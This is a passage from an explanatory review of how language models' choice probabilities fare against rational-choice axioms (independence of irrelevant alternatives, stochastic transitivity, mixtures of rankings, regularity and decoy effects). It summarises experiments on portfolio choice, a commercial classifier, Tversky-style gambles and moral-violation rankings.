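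and a comparison of two menus adds two such variances. Suppose adding an option shifts the log-odds by 0.2 nats and takes almost no probability itself. If the two original options are about equally likely, we need 800 choices from each menu to put this shift two standard errors from zero. If their probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05, we need about 4,200.

Ahn and colleagues suggest testing averages instead of ratios. Suppose each option is a shopping basket with a certain amount of wine, cheese and meat. If we divide a menu into two groups of baskets that don't overlap in their contents, the Luce rule implies that the average choice from the whole menu lies on the straight line between the average choices from the two groups. They prove that only the Luce rule satisfies both this property and a continuity condition. Averages are much easier to estimate, but the test only works for options with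 numerical features.

Researchers who can read a language model's logits don't have this problem. A single run gives the exact probability of each option in a menu, even if it is only 0.0001, and earlier runs don't affect later ones.

### Twelve models choosing portfolios

Buchanan and Foster used this in their June 2026 experiments. They tested twelve language models that answered with a single token, without reasoning first. Seven were open-weight models, whose logits they could read. For the other five, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, they relied mostly on repeated answers. Some of the models were already old, such as a 2024 version of GPT-4o.

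Each menu offered portfolios with expected returns from 2% to 18% and standard deviations from 10% to 55%. Buchanan and Foster also presented the menus with the labels swapped, and they scored the models on six indices from 0 to 1:

| Index | What a perfect score requires | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Only the listed labels have any probability | 0.758–1.000 |
| Reflexivity | Two identical portfolios have equal probabilities | 0.000–0.836 |
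| Monotonicity | A portfolio with a higher return and lower risk is always the likelier choice | 1.000 |
| Continuity | As one portfolio gradually improves from worse than another to better, the log-odds cross zero | 1.000 |
| Transitivity | Choices from three pairs never rank the portfolios in a circle | 0.857–1.000 |
| IIA | Adding a portfolio that is worse than both others leaves their odds unchanged | 0.122–0.920 |

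For IIA, the added portfolio had a lower return and a higher risk than either of the others, so it gave no obvious reason to change one's mind about them. If *D* is the change in their log-odds, the score for that comparison is

$$\frac{2}{1 + e^{|D|}}$$

A score of 0.5 corresponds to a shift of ln 3, or 1.10 nats, enough to move a probability from 0.50 to 0.75. The models' scores are averages over many menus. If the shift were the same on every menu, the lowest score, 0.122, would correspond to a shift of 2.7 nats, and the highest, 0.920, to a shift of 0.16 nats.

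| Model | Reflexivity | IIA | Nats per percentage point of return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.920 | 0.04 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.088 | 0.824 | 0.10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.269 | 0.763 | 0.16 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.797 | 0.327 | 0.25 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.014 | 0.644 | 0.31 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.001 | 0.322 | 0.63 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.000 | 0.122 | 1.48 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.000 | 0.503 | 0.28 |
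| GPT-4o | 0.009 | 0.301 | 0.38 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.072 | 0.498 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.008 | 0.586 | 0.49 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.000 | 0.802 | 1.04 |

No model satisfies IIA, but the scores are a poor guide to which model violates it most. The last column shows how strongly each model's log-odds respond to the utility that Buchanan and Foster fitted. Among the seven open-weight models (the first seven rows), the IIA score falls almost steadily as this response grows. If adding an option shrank every gap between logits by a tenth, a model with a gap of 1 nat would score 0.95 and a model with a gap of 10 nats would score 0.54, even though both gaps shrank by the same proportion. Consistent with this explanation, when Buchanan and Foster trained three copies of a model to have the same attitude to risk but increasingly large logit gaps, the IIA score fell from 0.95 to 0.86 and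 then to 0.50. The pattern doesn't hold among the five proprietary models, where Gemini has both the strongest response and the best score.

Sampling error also lowers the scores of the proprietary models. Buchanan and Foster collected 50 answers for each menu of three from the OpenAI and Anthropic models. Even if IIA held exactly, comparing 50 answers from each of two menus would give an average score of only about 0.85, because chance differences in either direction count as shifts. This assumes two equally likely options and no averaging over label orders. The error is larger when one option dominates, but IIA also fails in the open-weight models, whose scores have no sampling error.

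When A and B were the same portfolio, nine of the twelve models gave one label more than 95% of the combined probability on average (a reflexivity score below 0.1). The same bias can decide close choices between different portfolios, though Buchanan and Foster call it harmless when the portfolios are identical, because either answer leads to the same one. In the open-weight models, it determined 42% of answers when the two portfolios had equal fitted utilities, 14% when a higher return came with a higher risk, and none when one portfolio was better on both return and risk.

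When Buchanan and Foster asked four models to reason before answering, the label bias became stronger in all four and reversed direction in one. They suspect that position bias and IIA failures are closely related, but the correlation between the two scores across all twelve models is only about 0.24. Gemma 2, for example, treats identical options fairly evenly but has one of the lowest IIA scores.

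Despite these failures, Buchanan and Foster found that every model was risk-averse. They fitted a utility of μ − β(σ² + μ²), where μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation and a positive β means risk aversion. The fitted β ranged from about 0.003 to 0.011. If one portfolio had an expected return of 8% and a standard deviation of 20%, and another had 12% and 35%, the fitted values imply that Qwen 3 8B would choose the riskier one with probability 0.59, while Ministral 3 would choose the safer one with probability 0.65.

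The fitted risk attitude also depends on wording. When Buchanan and Foster listed the same portfolios in a compact format, the estimate of β for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.009 to 0.0002, which is almost risk-neutral. Ministral's estimate fell from 0.011 to 0.004.

Buchanan and Foster also trained Llama 3.1 8B to have a chosen attitude to risk. For each practice menu, training moved the log-odds towards the value implied by a target β. On new menus, the models trained with targets of 0.0001 and 0.0045 had estimated β values of 0.000087 and 0.00456. Both estimates are close to their targets, but they miss by three to four standard errors, although the paper claims they fall within the 95% interval. The IIA scores were 0.95 and 0.80 when the training objective included terms that rewarded constant odds, and 0.36 and 0.59 when it didn't. Developers can therefore get a good IIA score by training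 for it directly.

### A commercial classifier

In the pre-registered study *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Dushyant Rajput, Nirdesh Chauhan and Siddharth Kosaraju of AltSlate Labs, a small company, applied the clone test to Jev. Jev is a commercial model that takes a text, a question and a list of options, and returns a probability for each option. It classified customers' messages by what the customer wanted and news articles by topic. For each text, A was the right label and B was the wrong label to which Jev gave the highest probability. The researchers then added a third label and measured the change in the log-odds of A against B.

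Identical calls to Jev return slightly different probabilities, so noise alone would look like a shift. Rajput and colleagues therefore ran every menu twice and calculated

$$D^2 - \frac{n_2^2 + n_3^2}{2}$$

where *D* is the change in log-odds, and *n*<sub>2</sub> and *n*<sub>3</sub> are the differences between repeats of the menus with two and three options. If IIA holds, this averages zero however noisy the answers are. The square root of the average gives the typical size of the real shift.

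Over 299,463 calls, every kind of added label moved the odds. The typical shift in the two main collections of texts was between 0.20 and 0.52 nats, depending on the label, against noise of 0.15 to 0.17 nats. Even a label from an unrelated field, which received at most 0.1% of the probability, shifted the odds by 0.20 to 0.23 nats. A shift of 0.3 nats would move a probability of 0.70 to about 0.63 or 0.76. A change of that size matters to a business that acts only above a certain probability, but it seldom changes which label is most probable. Longer lists produced larger shifts, reaching about 1 nat when the researchers added enough unrelated labels to bring the list to 255.

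The direction of the shifts showed a similarity effect. A label resembling B took probability mainly from B, which moved the odds towards A by 0.10 nats on average. For the clone test, the added label was a paraphrase of B:

| | Before | After | Luce rule, exact copy | Elimination by aspects, exact copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right label, A | 0.656 | 0.640 | 0.49 | 0.656 |
| Wrong label, B | 0.344 | 0.236 | 0.26 | 0.172 |
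| Paraphrase of B | – | 0.124 | 0.26 | 0.172 |

The right label lost almost none of its share, as elimination by aspects predicts, but the paraphrase took only about a third of the pair's share. The log-odds of A rose by 0.37 against B alone, about half of ln 2, and fell by 0.11 against B and the paraphrase together. Under the rules Rajput and colleagues set in advance, this result falls between the two theories.

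Elimination by aspects in its general form can still fit this result, because a paraphrase isn't an exact copy. With A's weight set to 1, the theory gives exactly these average probabilities if the aspects shared by B and its paraphrase have a weight of 0.452 and their own aspects have weights of 0.072 and 0.038, respectively. But the theory has three adjustable weights to fit three free probabilities, so the good fit isn't evidence for it either.

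Rajput and colleagues ran the same test on two smaller models. One of them, Kev-4B, nearly satisfies IIA because it scores each option separately before turning the scores into probabilities, so the other options can't affect an option's score. Its log-odds moved by just 0.01 to 0.03 nats. Adding the paraphrase lowered the log-odds of A against B and the paraphrase combined by 0.56, which is what the Luce rule predicts if the paraphrase has about three quarters of B's strength.

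The second comparison used Qwen3.5-4B-Base, an ordinary language model with the whole list in its prompt. Its log-odds typically moved by 0.70 to 1.10 nats. Adding the paraphrase shifted the log-odds of A against B in opposite directions on different texts, and these shifts cancelled out, so the average changed by only −0.01. Reporting only the average would have hidden the violation of the Luce rule.

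Satisfying IIA isn't necessarily an advantage when choosing labels. On difficult texts, adding unrelated labels to bring the list to 255 lowered Kev-4B's accuracy from 75% to 58%, because each wrong label took its own share of the probability. Jev's accuracy fell less, from 73% to 63%. Rajput and colleagues made Jev's scores almost independent of the list by asking a separate yes-or-no question about each label, but this method picked the right label 8.7 percentage points less often.

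These tasks have right answers, so the probabilities show which label Jev rates most plausible but are weak evidence of preferences. The study covers only one version of Jev. Anthropic's model Claude helped with the design, analysis and writing. The data are available only on request.

Other work suggests that the failure extends beyond Jev. *Rigel-Ladon* (2026), which builds on the Jev study, measured two classifiers' odds between pairs of labels and used the Luce rule to predict the probabilities on longer lists. The predicted probability of the right label differed from the measured one by 9 to 23 percentage points on average. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) found similar failures when language models answered questions from a survey of people's values. It illustrates them with a question about the importance of family, where "very important" has a probability of 84% and "not very important"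 7%. Removing the answer "not at all important", which had little probability, might change these to 75% and 15%, shifting the log odds between them by almost 0.9 nats.

### What a failure rules out

These failures refute the specific claim that each option has a fixed strength which determines its odds on every menu. We therefore can't assume that a portfolio's logit gap on one list will be the same on another, even if we know the first gap to many decimal places.

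But a chooser can have preferences without fixed strengths. The commuter who treats two buses as one option has clear, stable preferences between buses and taxis. Xu and colleagues' dog and cat lovers all have firm tastes, and a model that imitates such a population would violate IIA for the same reason. Someone who takes an apple when there are several in a basket, but leaves the last one, cares about being polite, and what is polite depends on the menu. A customer who can't study every dish may look at different ones when the menu changes.

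A new menu can also change the strength of preferences without changing their content. Suppose adding a dominated portfolio halves all the log-odds between the others. IIA then fails badly, but the rankings and the relative sizes of the utility differences stay the same, just as they would if the temperature had doubled. If the log-odds instead move by unrelated amounts, and sometimes change sign, the relative values depend on the menu. Buchanan and Foster's index can't distinguish these cases, because it records only the size of each shift. Plotting the log-odds from the larger menus against those from the pairs would distinguish them. Points along a straight line through zero would mean that only the temperature had changed, and scattered points would be evidence against a stable utility for each portfolio.

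## What does stochastic transitivity test, and do language models satisfy it?

A chooser whose odds between two options change when others are added may still rank the options consistently. Transitivity is a test for such a ranking that uses only choices between pairs. Its textbook form requires someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water to prefer tea to water. If this fails, no utility function can represent the preferences, because any numbers that put tea above coffee and coffee above water also put tea above water. But the textbook form doesn't cover someone who chooses tea over coffee seven times in ten. Researchers have therefore proposed several probabilistic versions, and the same choices can satisfy one and violate another.

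### Weak, moderate and strong transitivity

Suppose someone takes tea over coffee with probability *p* and coffee over water with probability *q*, and both are at least 1/2. The three conditions in *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) set a minimum for *r*, the probability of taking tea over water:

- Weak stochastic transitivity requires *r* to be at least 1/2.
- Moderate stochastic transitivity requires *r* to be greater than the smaller of *p* and *q*, unless all three are equal.
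- Strong stochastic transitivity requires *r* to be at least as large as the larger of *p* and *q*.

Each condition must hold for every set of three options. Strong transitivity implies moderate, and moderate implies weak.

The Luce rule goes further and fixes *r* exactly, because its log-odds add along a chain of comparisons. If *p* is 0.7 and *q* is 0.8, the log-odds of tea over water are 0.85 + 1.39 = 2.23 nats, so *r* must be about 0.90.

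Other independent-noise utility models predict slightly different values (0.91 with Thurstone's Gaussian noise), but all of them imply strong transitivity. In these models, the probability of choosing one option over another depends only on the gap between their utilities, and a larger gap never lowers it. The tea–water gap is the sum of the tea–coffee and coffee–water gaps, so it is at least as large as either.

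Sensible choosers can violate strong transitivity. Suppose a commuter is equally likely to take a bus or a taxi, and the bus company adds a second bus that is identical but a penny cheaper. The commuter always takes the cheaper bus over the more expensive one. Strong transitivity then requires the commuter to take the cheaper bus over the taxi every time, though saving a penny would barely affect that choice. A probability of 0.51 seems more plausible, and it satisfies moderate transitivity. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) reports that seven open-weight models violate strong transitivity. This is evidence against independent noise around fixed utilities, but not yet against stable preferences.

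### Mixtures of rankings

In a random utility model, chance draws a ranking and the chooser follows it. Every ranking in the mixture is transitive, but the mixture needn't satisfy even weak transitivity. It has to satisfy the triangle inequality instead:

$$P(a \text{ over } b) + P(b \text{ over } c) - P(a \text{ over } c) \le 1$$

Suppose tea ranks above coffee on 90% of occasions and coffee ranks above water on 90%. Each ranking is reversed on only 10% of occasions, so both hold on at least 80%, and whenever both hold, tea ranks above water. The probability of tea over water must therefore be at least 0.8. A probability of 0.6 is impossible, although 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6 satisfy weak transitivity.

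Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, give an example of the opposite case. A student's adviser always chooses the meeting place nearest to where she is teaching that day. Her ranking is alumni centre, library, coffee shop on Mondays; library, coffee shop, alumni centre on Wednesdays; and coffee shop, alumni centre, library on Fridays. If the student offers each pair of places equally often on each day, two times in three the adviser chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre. These majorities form a cycle and violate weak transitivity, even though she has a clear ranking every day. The same thing can happen when three voters with these rankings vote on pairs, as the Marquis de Condorcet pointed out in 1785.

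The table shows what each condition requires of *r* for three pairs of values of *p* and *q*:

| | 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.7 and 0.8 | 0.9 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of rankings | at least 0.20 | at least 0.50 | at least 0.80 |
| Weak transitivity | at least 0.50 | at least 0.50 | at least 0.50 |
| Moderate transitivity | at least 0.60 | above 0.70 | at least 0.90 |
| Strong transitivity | at least 0.60 | at least 0.80 | at least 0.90 |
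| Luce rule | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

Moderate transitivity implies the triangle inequality, because the smaller of two probabilities is never less than their sum minus one. With up to five options, any pairwise probabilities that satisfy all the triangle inequalities fit some mixture of rankings. With six or more options, the probabilities must meet further conditions to fit a mixture.

Weak transitivity and the triangle inequality correspond to different explanations of why choices vary. Weak transitivity suits a chooser who has one ranking but makes mistakes, as long as they pick the higher-ranked option at least half the time in every pair. Probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6 could arise this way if mistakes are rare for some pairs and common for others. The triangle inequality suits a chooser who makes no mistakes but whose ranking changes.

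### Tversky's cycles

Tversky's 1969 experiment tried to produce cycles in people's choices. Subjects answered the same ten questions twenty times each. One set of gambles ran from a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of winning $4.00, in steps of 1/24 and 25 cents. Tversky expected people to ignore the 1/24 difference and take the larger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles, but to take the better chance when comparing the two ends. These choices would form a cycle. Eight of 18 volunteers took part in the main experiment. Tversky counted a subject as preferring whichever gamble in a pair they chose most of the time. He found cycles among these majority choices and concluded that individuals could be intransitive.

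Regenwetter and colleagues object that majorities can form a cycle even if the person, like the adviser, has a transitive ranking at every moment. They also doubt Tversky's statistics. In 1985, Iverson and Falmagne had reanalysed his data with a more suitable test and found that only one of his violations of weak transitivity was significant. Regenwetter and colleagues counted over 600 citations of Tversky's paper in 20 years, and fewer than 25 of the reanalysis. A Bayesian analysis in 2005 supported Tversky's conclusion, but none of the models it compared was a mixture of rankings.

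Regenwetter and colleagues then tested for mixtures of rankings in 107 data sets that each pooled the choices of many people. Twelve fell outside what any mixture allows, and four of those deviations were significant at the 5% level, about as many as chance alone could produce. We can infer little about individuals from these data sets, because people who each have a different fixed ranking also produce a mixture when their choices are pooled. But Regenwetter and colleagues also reanalysed studies of individuals, including Tversky's, and concluded that people's preferences appear to be generally transitive.

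Indifference makes false cycles likely. If someone is indifferent between three options and tosses a fair coin for each choice, the majorities in a sample will form a cycle one time in four. With seven options, a sample will almost always contain at least one cycle. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (2026) points out that the theory behind existing tests excludes indifference, because it assumes that no pair has a choice probability of exactly 1/2.

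### Llama models and Tversky's gambles

In early work on language models, Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024) found that models comparing options had poor transitivity and strongly favoured options in certain positions. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, found a more favourable result using the gambles from the human experiments.

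Song and colleagues tested ten of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Half were base models, trained only to predict text, and half were chat or instruct models, which Meta had trained further to converse and follow instructions. The researchers used three sets of five gambles from Tversky and two such sets from a later study. They wrote each question in six formats, for example giving the chances as fractions or percentages, and presented each pair in both orders. The prompt ended with "I choose Gamble", and the model completed it with a single token. They used ten random seeds, which produced 60,000 choices in total.

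For each model, format and set of gambles, Song and colleagues calculated a Bayes factor for weak transitivity and another for a mixture of rankings. Each Bayes factor measured how well the hypothesis predicted the data relative to an alternative that allowed any pairwise probabilities. A value above 3.16 counted as substantial evidence for transitivity, and a value below 0.316 as substantial evidence against it.

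Only 11 of the 600 Bayes factors gave substantial evidence against transitivity, ten against a mixture of rankings and one against weak transitivity. All 11 came from chat or instruct models, including seven from Llama 3 8B Instruct. Six of the 11 came from the format with percentages and dollar signs. A mixture of rankings described the data best in most cases, and did so consistently for the base models.

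This is weaker evidence of stable rankings than it seems, because Song and colleagues pooled the two presentation orders. A model that always answers "1", regardless of the gambles, has no ranking, but after pooling, it has chosen each gamble in every pair ten times. Probabilities of one half satisfy both conditions. Only about 5% of all possible sets of pairwise probabilities for five options fit a mixture of rankings, but about 95% of the sets that are plausible after ten-ten splits on every pair do. If all probabilities are equally likely beforehand, the Bayes factor for a mixture is therefore nearly 20. For weak transitivity, it is exactly 1, which is inconclusive.

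Choosing by coin toss would produce much the same result, so the base models may have done well because they paid little attention to the gambles. The tuned models may have failed more often because they answered more decisively. Song and colleagues suggest instead that the further training made answers more varied and sensitive to context.

### Ranking moral violations

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked five models which of two situations is morally worse. Instead of sampling answers, they read the probabilities of "1" and "2" directly. The models were Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, all without reasoning.

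Each situation violates one of seven principles: authority, emotional care, physical care, fairness, liberty, loyalty or sanctity. For example, a boy throws rocks at cows (physical care), a man forbids his wife to wear clothes he hasn't approved (liberty), and a former general says he would never buy an American product (loyalty). Wasson and colleagues arranged the situations in six blocks of decreasing severity. Each block has one violation of each principle, which makes 21 pairs. They presented each pair in both orders and analysed the orders separately, which gave 12 sets of 21 probabilities for each model.

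Three tests were applied to each set. The first, weak transitivity, requires a single ranking that the model follows at least half the time on every pair. The second raises this threshold to 90%. The third used a computer search to check whether any weighted mixture of the 5,040 possible rankings reproduced the probabilities.

| Sets passed, out of 12 | Weak transitivity | 90% standard | Mixture of rankings |
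|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| All models, out of 60 | 36 | 8 | 13 |

Weak transitivity held in 36 of 60 sets, whereas 21 probabilities drawn at random would satisfy it only 0.24% of the time. Many of the failures were also small, though Wasson and colleagues describe the structure as partial and unstable. GPT-5.2 failed only in the second block, where a single group of three violations formed a cycle in both orders: a staff member talking over the mayor's speech, a boy telling a woman she looks like her overweight bulldog, and the general who won't buy American. DeepSeek had a cycle among the same three, again in both orders. Something about these situations seems to cause the cycle. Different pairs may call attention to different aspects, as Tversky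 expected of his gambles.

The low score for mixtures is harder to interpret, because the test shows whether a set fails but not by how much. A model with one firm ranking and a tiny, uneven error rate can fail. For example, probabilities of 0.999, 0.999 and 0.99 fail because the third would have to be at least 0.998. Llama 4's only set that meets the 90% standard doesn't fit any mixture, even though probabilities that meet that standard can't violate a triangle inequality by more than 0.1.

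Whether pairwise probabilities fit a mixture of rankings also depends on the temperature. At temperature 1, probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6 fit no mixture. At temperature 2, the same logits give 0.75, 0.75 and 0.55, which fit one. The 90% standard has the same weakness, since a probability of 0.75 becomes 0.9 when the temperature is halved. For one-token answers, changing the temperature multiplies all the log-odds by the same factor, so it doesn't change whether weak, moderate or strong transitivity holds, or whether log-odds add along a chain.

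### Reversing the order

A model can pass all these tests without considering the violations being compared. Suppose the prompts always list authority before fairness or loyalty, and fairness before loyalty. A model that always answers "1" would then produce a transitive ranking that matches the listing order. Reversing the order in every prompt would reverse the ranking.

Reversing the presentation order changed the ranking, or the group of violations that formed cycles, in 26 of 30 cases (five models on six blocks each). It changed whether the model satisfied weak transitivity in eight cases and whether it fitted a mixture in five. The four cases where the ranking and the group of violations stayed the same were three of GPT-5.2's blocks and one of DeepSeek's.

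The figure of 26 includes changes of very different sizes. In its first block, GPT-5.2 only swapped authority and sanctity, which were next to each other. In Gemini's fifth block, almost everything changed:

| Order of presentation | Gemini's ranking, from worst to least bad |
|---|---|
| Original | physical care, sanctity, emotional care, liberty, fairness, authority, loyalty |
| Reversed | loyalty, authority, fairness, emotional care, liberty, sanctity, physical care |

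The second ranking is the first one backwards, apart from one swap. Llama 4 and Grok each had a block with the same pattern, also with one swap. A strong habit of choosing one position could produce these mirror images, but only if the prompts listed the violations in nearly the same order as the ranking. That would be quite a coincidence, because GPT-5.2 ranked the fifth block exactly as Gemini did in the original order, and its ranking changed little when the order was reversed. A mix-up over which violation "1" stood for in some of the reversed prompts would also produce mirror images. Wasson and colleagues have published the probabilities and their code, so others can check.

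If the reversals are real, these models had no fixed ranking of the violations in those blocks, even where they satisfied weak transitivity in both orders.

### False order from averages

Researchers often average a model's answers over many questions before analysing them. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each pair's 12 probabilities, every model except Llama 4 satisfied both weak transitivity and the test for mixtures. The four that passed all ranked physical care as the worst violation and loyalty as the least bad, as most people had in an earlier study. Gemini passed the test for mixtures on the averaged probabilities, although it had failed on every individual set.

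If several sets of choice probabilities each fit a mixture of rankings, their average does too, because a mixture of mixtures is still a mixture. But the average can also fit when none of the original sets does. For example, suppose a model's probabilities for three pairs are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6 in one presentation order and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4 in the other. Neither set fits a mixture of rankings, but the averages are all 0.5, which do fit one.

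Averaging sets of choice probabilities can create or remove weak transitivity. In an example from Wasson and colleagues, the probabilities of choosing *x* over *y*, *y* over *z* and *x* over *z* are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 in one set, which gives the ranking *x*, *y*, *z*. In another set they are 0.2, 0.9 and 0, which gives *y*, *z*, *x*. The averages are 0.55, 0.75 and 0.45, which violate weak transitivity because they favor *x* over *y*, *y* over *z* and *z* over *x*.

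Wasson and colleagues write that the average rankings match none of the models' single sets. Their full results support this for Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. But GPT-5.2's ranking in the fourth block matched its average ranking exactly in both presentation orders, so the average describes at least some of its choices.

Even a genuine ranking might reflect severity rather than principles, because the blocks only roughly equalize severity. In every block, people had rated the violation of physical care as more serious than the violation of loyalty, by 0.8 to 1.3 points on a five-point scale. A model that simply predicted these ratings would also put physical care above loyalty. Wasson and colleagues therefore separate the question of whether a ranking exists, which doesn't depend on the labels, from the question of what it ranks.

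### Is the first token a choice?

Reading exact probabilities prevents chance from creating a cycle. In every model, the two labels together had an average of at least 98% of the probability, so rescaling their probabilities to sum to 1 made little difference.

Wasson and colleagues acknowledge that treating this first token as the model's choice is an assumption. The model has to answer with a number immediately, so the probabilities describe what it would answer without reasoning first. Other researchers have found that models sometimes reach a different conclusion when they can elaborate before answering. The method also excludes models whose developers don't release token probabilities, such as Anthropic's Claude.

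These results therefore apply to snap answers. They are still useful because many applications ask for only a label or number. But a person's snap answers might not show a consistent moral ranking either.

### Models that reason first

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, compared models with and without reasoning on four axioms of rational choice, including transitivity. The models that reasoned before answering were consistently more likely to satisfy the axioms. The main score combines all four axioms, so it doesn't show how much transitivity improved.

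The improvement may also depend on the task. Tak and colleagues found that reasoning models tend to choose the gamble with the higher expected value unless told otherwise. The expected values of Tversky's gambles rise steadily from $1.46 to $1.83, so a model that calculated them and chose the higher one would make transitive choices by applying a formula, whatever it preferred. There is no such formula for other comparisons, such as between a boy who throws rocks at cows and a general who won't buy American products.

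Some of the models that Chawla and colleagues tested reason before they answer, and these also violated strong transitivity. Even a model that satisfies the axioms can pursue objectives its developers wouldn't want, as *Revealed Rationality* (2026) notes. Song and colleagues cite a study which found that even fruit flies choose mates transitively.

Testing weak transitivity in a reasoning model takes many samples. We need about 400 complete answers to one prompt to distinguish a choice probability of 0.55 from 0.5 by two standard errors. A single block of moral violations, with 21 pairs in two orders, would take nearly 17,000 answers. With far fewer answers, a nearly indifferent model would appear to choose A over B, B over C, and C over A.

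## Can any mixture of stable rankings explain a model's choices?

A chooser whose ranking changes at random can violate IIA and weak transitivity even if it has a definite ranking each time it chooses. The most general model of this kind allows any mixture of rankings, as long as the mixture is the same for every menu. Pairwise choices that violate the triangle inequality rule out such a mixture, but pairwise choices can't show how the chooser reacts when a third option is added. A full test checks whether one distribution over rankings reproduces the choice probabilities on every menu.

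### Regularity and the attraction effect

If a woman takes tea from a menu of tea, coffee and water, she must rank tea above coffee that morning, so she would also have taken tea if there had been no water. Her probability of choosing tea therefore can't be higher with water on the menu than without it. Every mixture of rankings satisfies regularity, the condition that adding an option to a menu never raises the choice probability of an option already there.

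Regularity is weaker than IIA. The commuter who treats the red and blue buses as one option violates IIA but not regularity, because the blue bus takes probability only from the red one.

In 1982, Huber, Payne and Puto described a way to make people violate regularity. Suppose a commuter takes a taxi half the time and the bus half the time. A second taxi firm then opens, slightly slower and more expensive than the first but still faster than the bus. The first taxi beats the second on both speed and price, while the bus beats it only on price. The second taxi is a decoy, and adding it tends to make people favour the option that beats it on both counts, which is called the attraction effect. If the probability of choosing the first taxi rises from 0.50 to 0.60, with 0.38 for the bus and 0.02 for the decoy, no mixture of rankings can explain the choices.

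Some definitions of the effect don't require a violation of regularity. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) defines it as a reversal, in which the decoy changes which of the two original options is more popular. Suppose the bus starts at 0.55 and the taxi at 0.45, and the decoy takes 0.15 from the bus alone. The taxi is now more popular than the bus, 0.45 to 0.40, without having gained any share, and a mixture of rankings can still produce these probabilities. But if every ranking in the mixture puts the original taxi above the decoy, the chooser never takes the decoy, so adding it can't change the probability of either original option.

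A chooser can show the attraction effect and still have fixed priorities. Suppose the commuter gives speed a weight of 0.45 and price a weight of 0.55, and scores each option by how many others it beats on each attribute. With two options, the taxi scores 0.45 and the bus 0.55, so the bus wins. When the decoy is added, the taxi beats two options on speed and one on price, for a score of 1.45. The bus beats two on price and none on speed, for 1.10, so the taxi wins even though the weights are the same. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* derives the reversal from the same shift in ranks. A violation of regularity therefore rules out mixtures of fixed rankings of the options, but it doesn't rule out other stable priorities, such as fixed weights on attributes.

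### Decoys and language models

In *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (Valkanova and Yordanov, 2024), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 acted as recruiters choosing between candidates. Both models showed a significant attraction effect, which persisted when the prompt warned them about decoys. Irrelevant details of the decoy candidate, such as gender, strengthened the effect.

*A Study of Context Effect in Large Language Models* (Xie, Huang and Busemeyer, 2025) found attraction, similarity, compromise and repulsion effects in several GPT models. In the compromise effect, adding an extreme option makes a middling one more popular. In the repulsion effect, adding a decoy makes the option that beats it less popular. The models showed all four effects consistently, though not in quite the same circumstances as people do. Since attraction and repulsion are opposite effects, a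 decoy's effect on a model must depend on the details of the menu.

In *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (2025), a language model guided the route choices of simulated travellers. Adding a third road that 2% of them used raised the second road's share from 69% to 74%. In another setting, adding a third road that took 1% of the traffic raised the second road's share from 55% to 66%. Both increases violate regularity. However, the shares come from a learning process in which travellers adjust their routes over time, so they aren't single choices from a fixed menu.

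The Jev classifier study, *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, tested for attraction by adding labels that resembled an existing label without being worse. Adding a label similar to the wrong one produced a similarity effect, which is the opposite of attraction. Adding a label similar to the right one hardly moved the odds when it was listed last (0.01 nats), but moved them 0.10 nats towards the right label when it was listed first.

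Jev's answers nevertheless appear to violate regularity. Adding an unrelated label typically caused a shift of at least 0.20 nats. If the two original labels had probabilities of 0.65 and 0.35, a shift of 0.20 nats would raise one of them by four or five percentage points. The added label received at most 0.1% of the probability, so the shift could not have come from both original labels falling. Averages over many texts don't show this because different labels gain on different texts.

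Decoys may have only a small effect on people's choices outside the laboratory. Devine et al. (2025) examined 3.6 million wine purchases in British supermarkets and found that decoys changed preferences by roughly 1%. Language models' training data presumably includes descriptions of the effect, so the models might reproduce textbook examples from memory. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), which tests whether models can stand in for particular consumers, therefore uses newly invented examples for its decoy experiment.

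### The Block-Marschak inequalities

Regularity is necessary for a mixture of rankings, but it isn't always sufficient. The complete conditions are the Block-Marschak inequalities. For every menu *M* and every option *a* in it,

$$\sum_{E \supseteq M} (-1)^{|E|-|M|}\, P(a \text{ from } E) \;\ge\; 0$$

The sum runs over *M* and every larger menu *E* that contains it. A term is added when *E* has an even number of options beyond those in *M* and subtracted when that number is odd. If the choices come from a mixture of rankings, the sum is the probability that *a* ranks above everything else in *M* and below everything outside it. A probability can't be negative, so the inequality must hold.

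For three options, the inequalities for tea are:

| Menu *M* | Inequality | What the left side measures |
|---|---|---|
| Tea, coffee, water | *P*(tea from all three) ≥ 0 | Tea ranks first |
| Tea, coffee | *P*(tea over coffee) − *P*(tea from all three) ≥ 0 | The ranking is water, tea, coffee |
| Tea, water | *P*(tea over water) − *P*(tea from all three) ≥ 0 | The ranking is coffee, tea, water |
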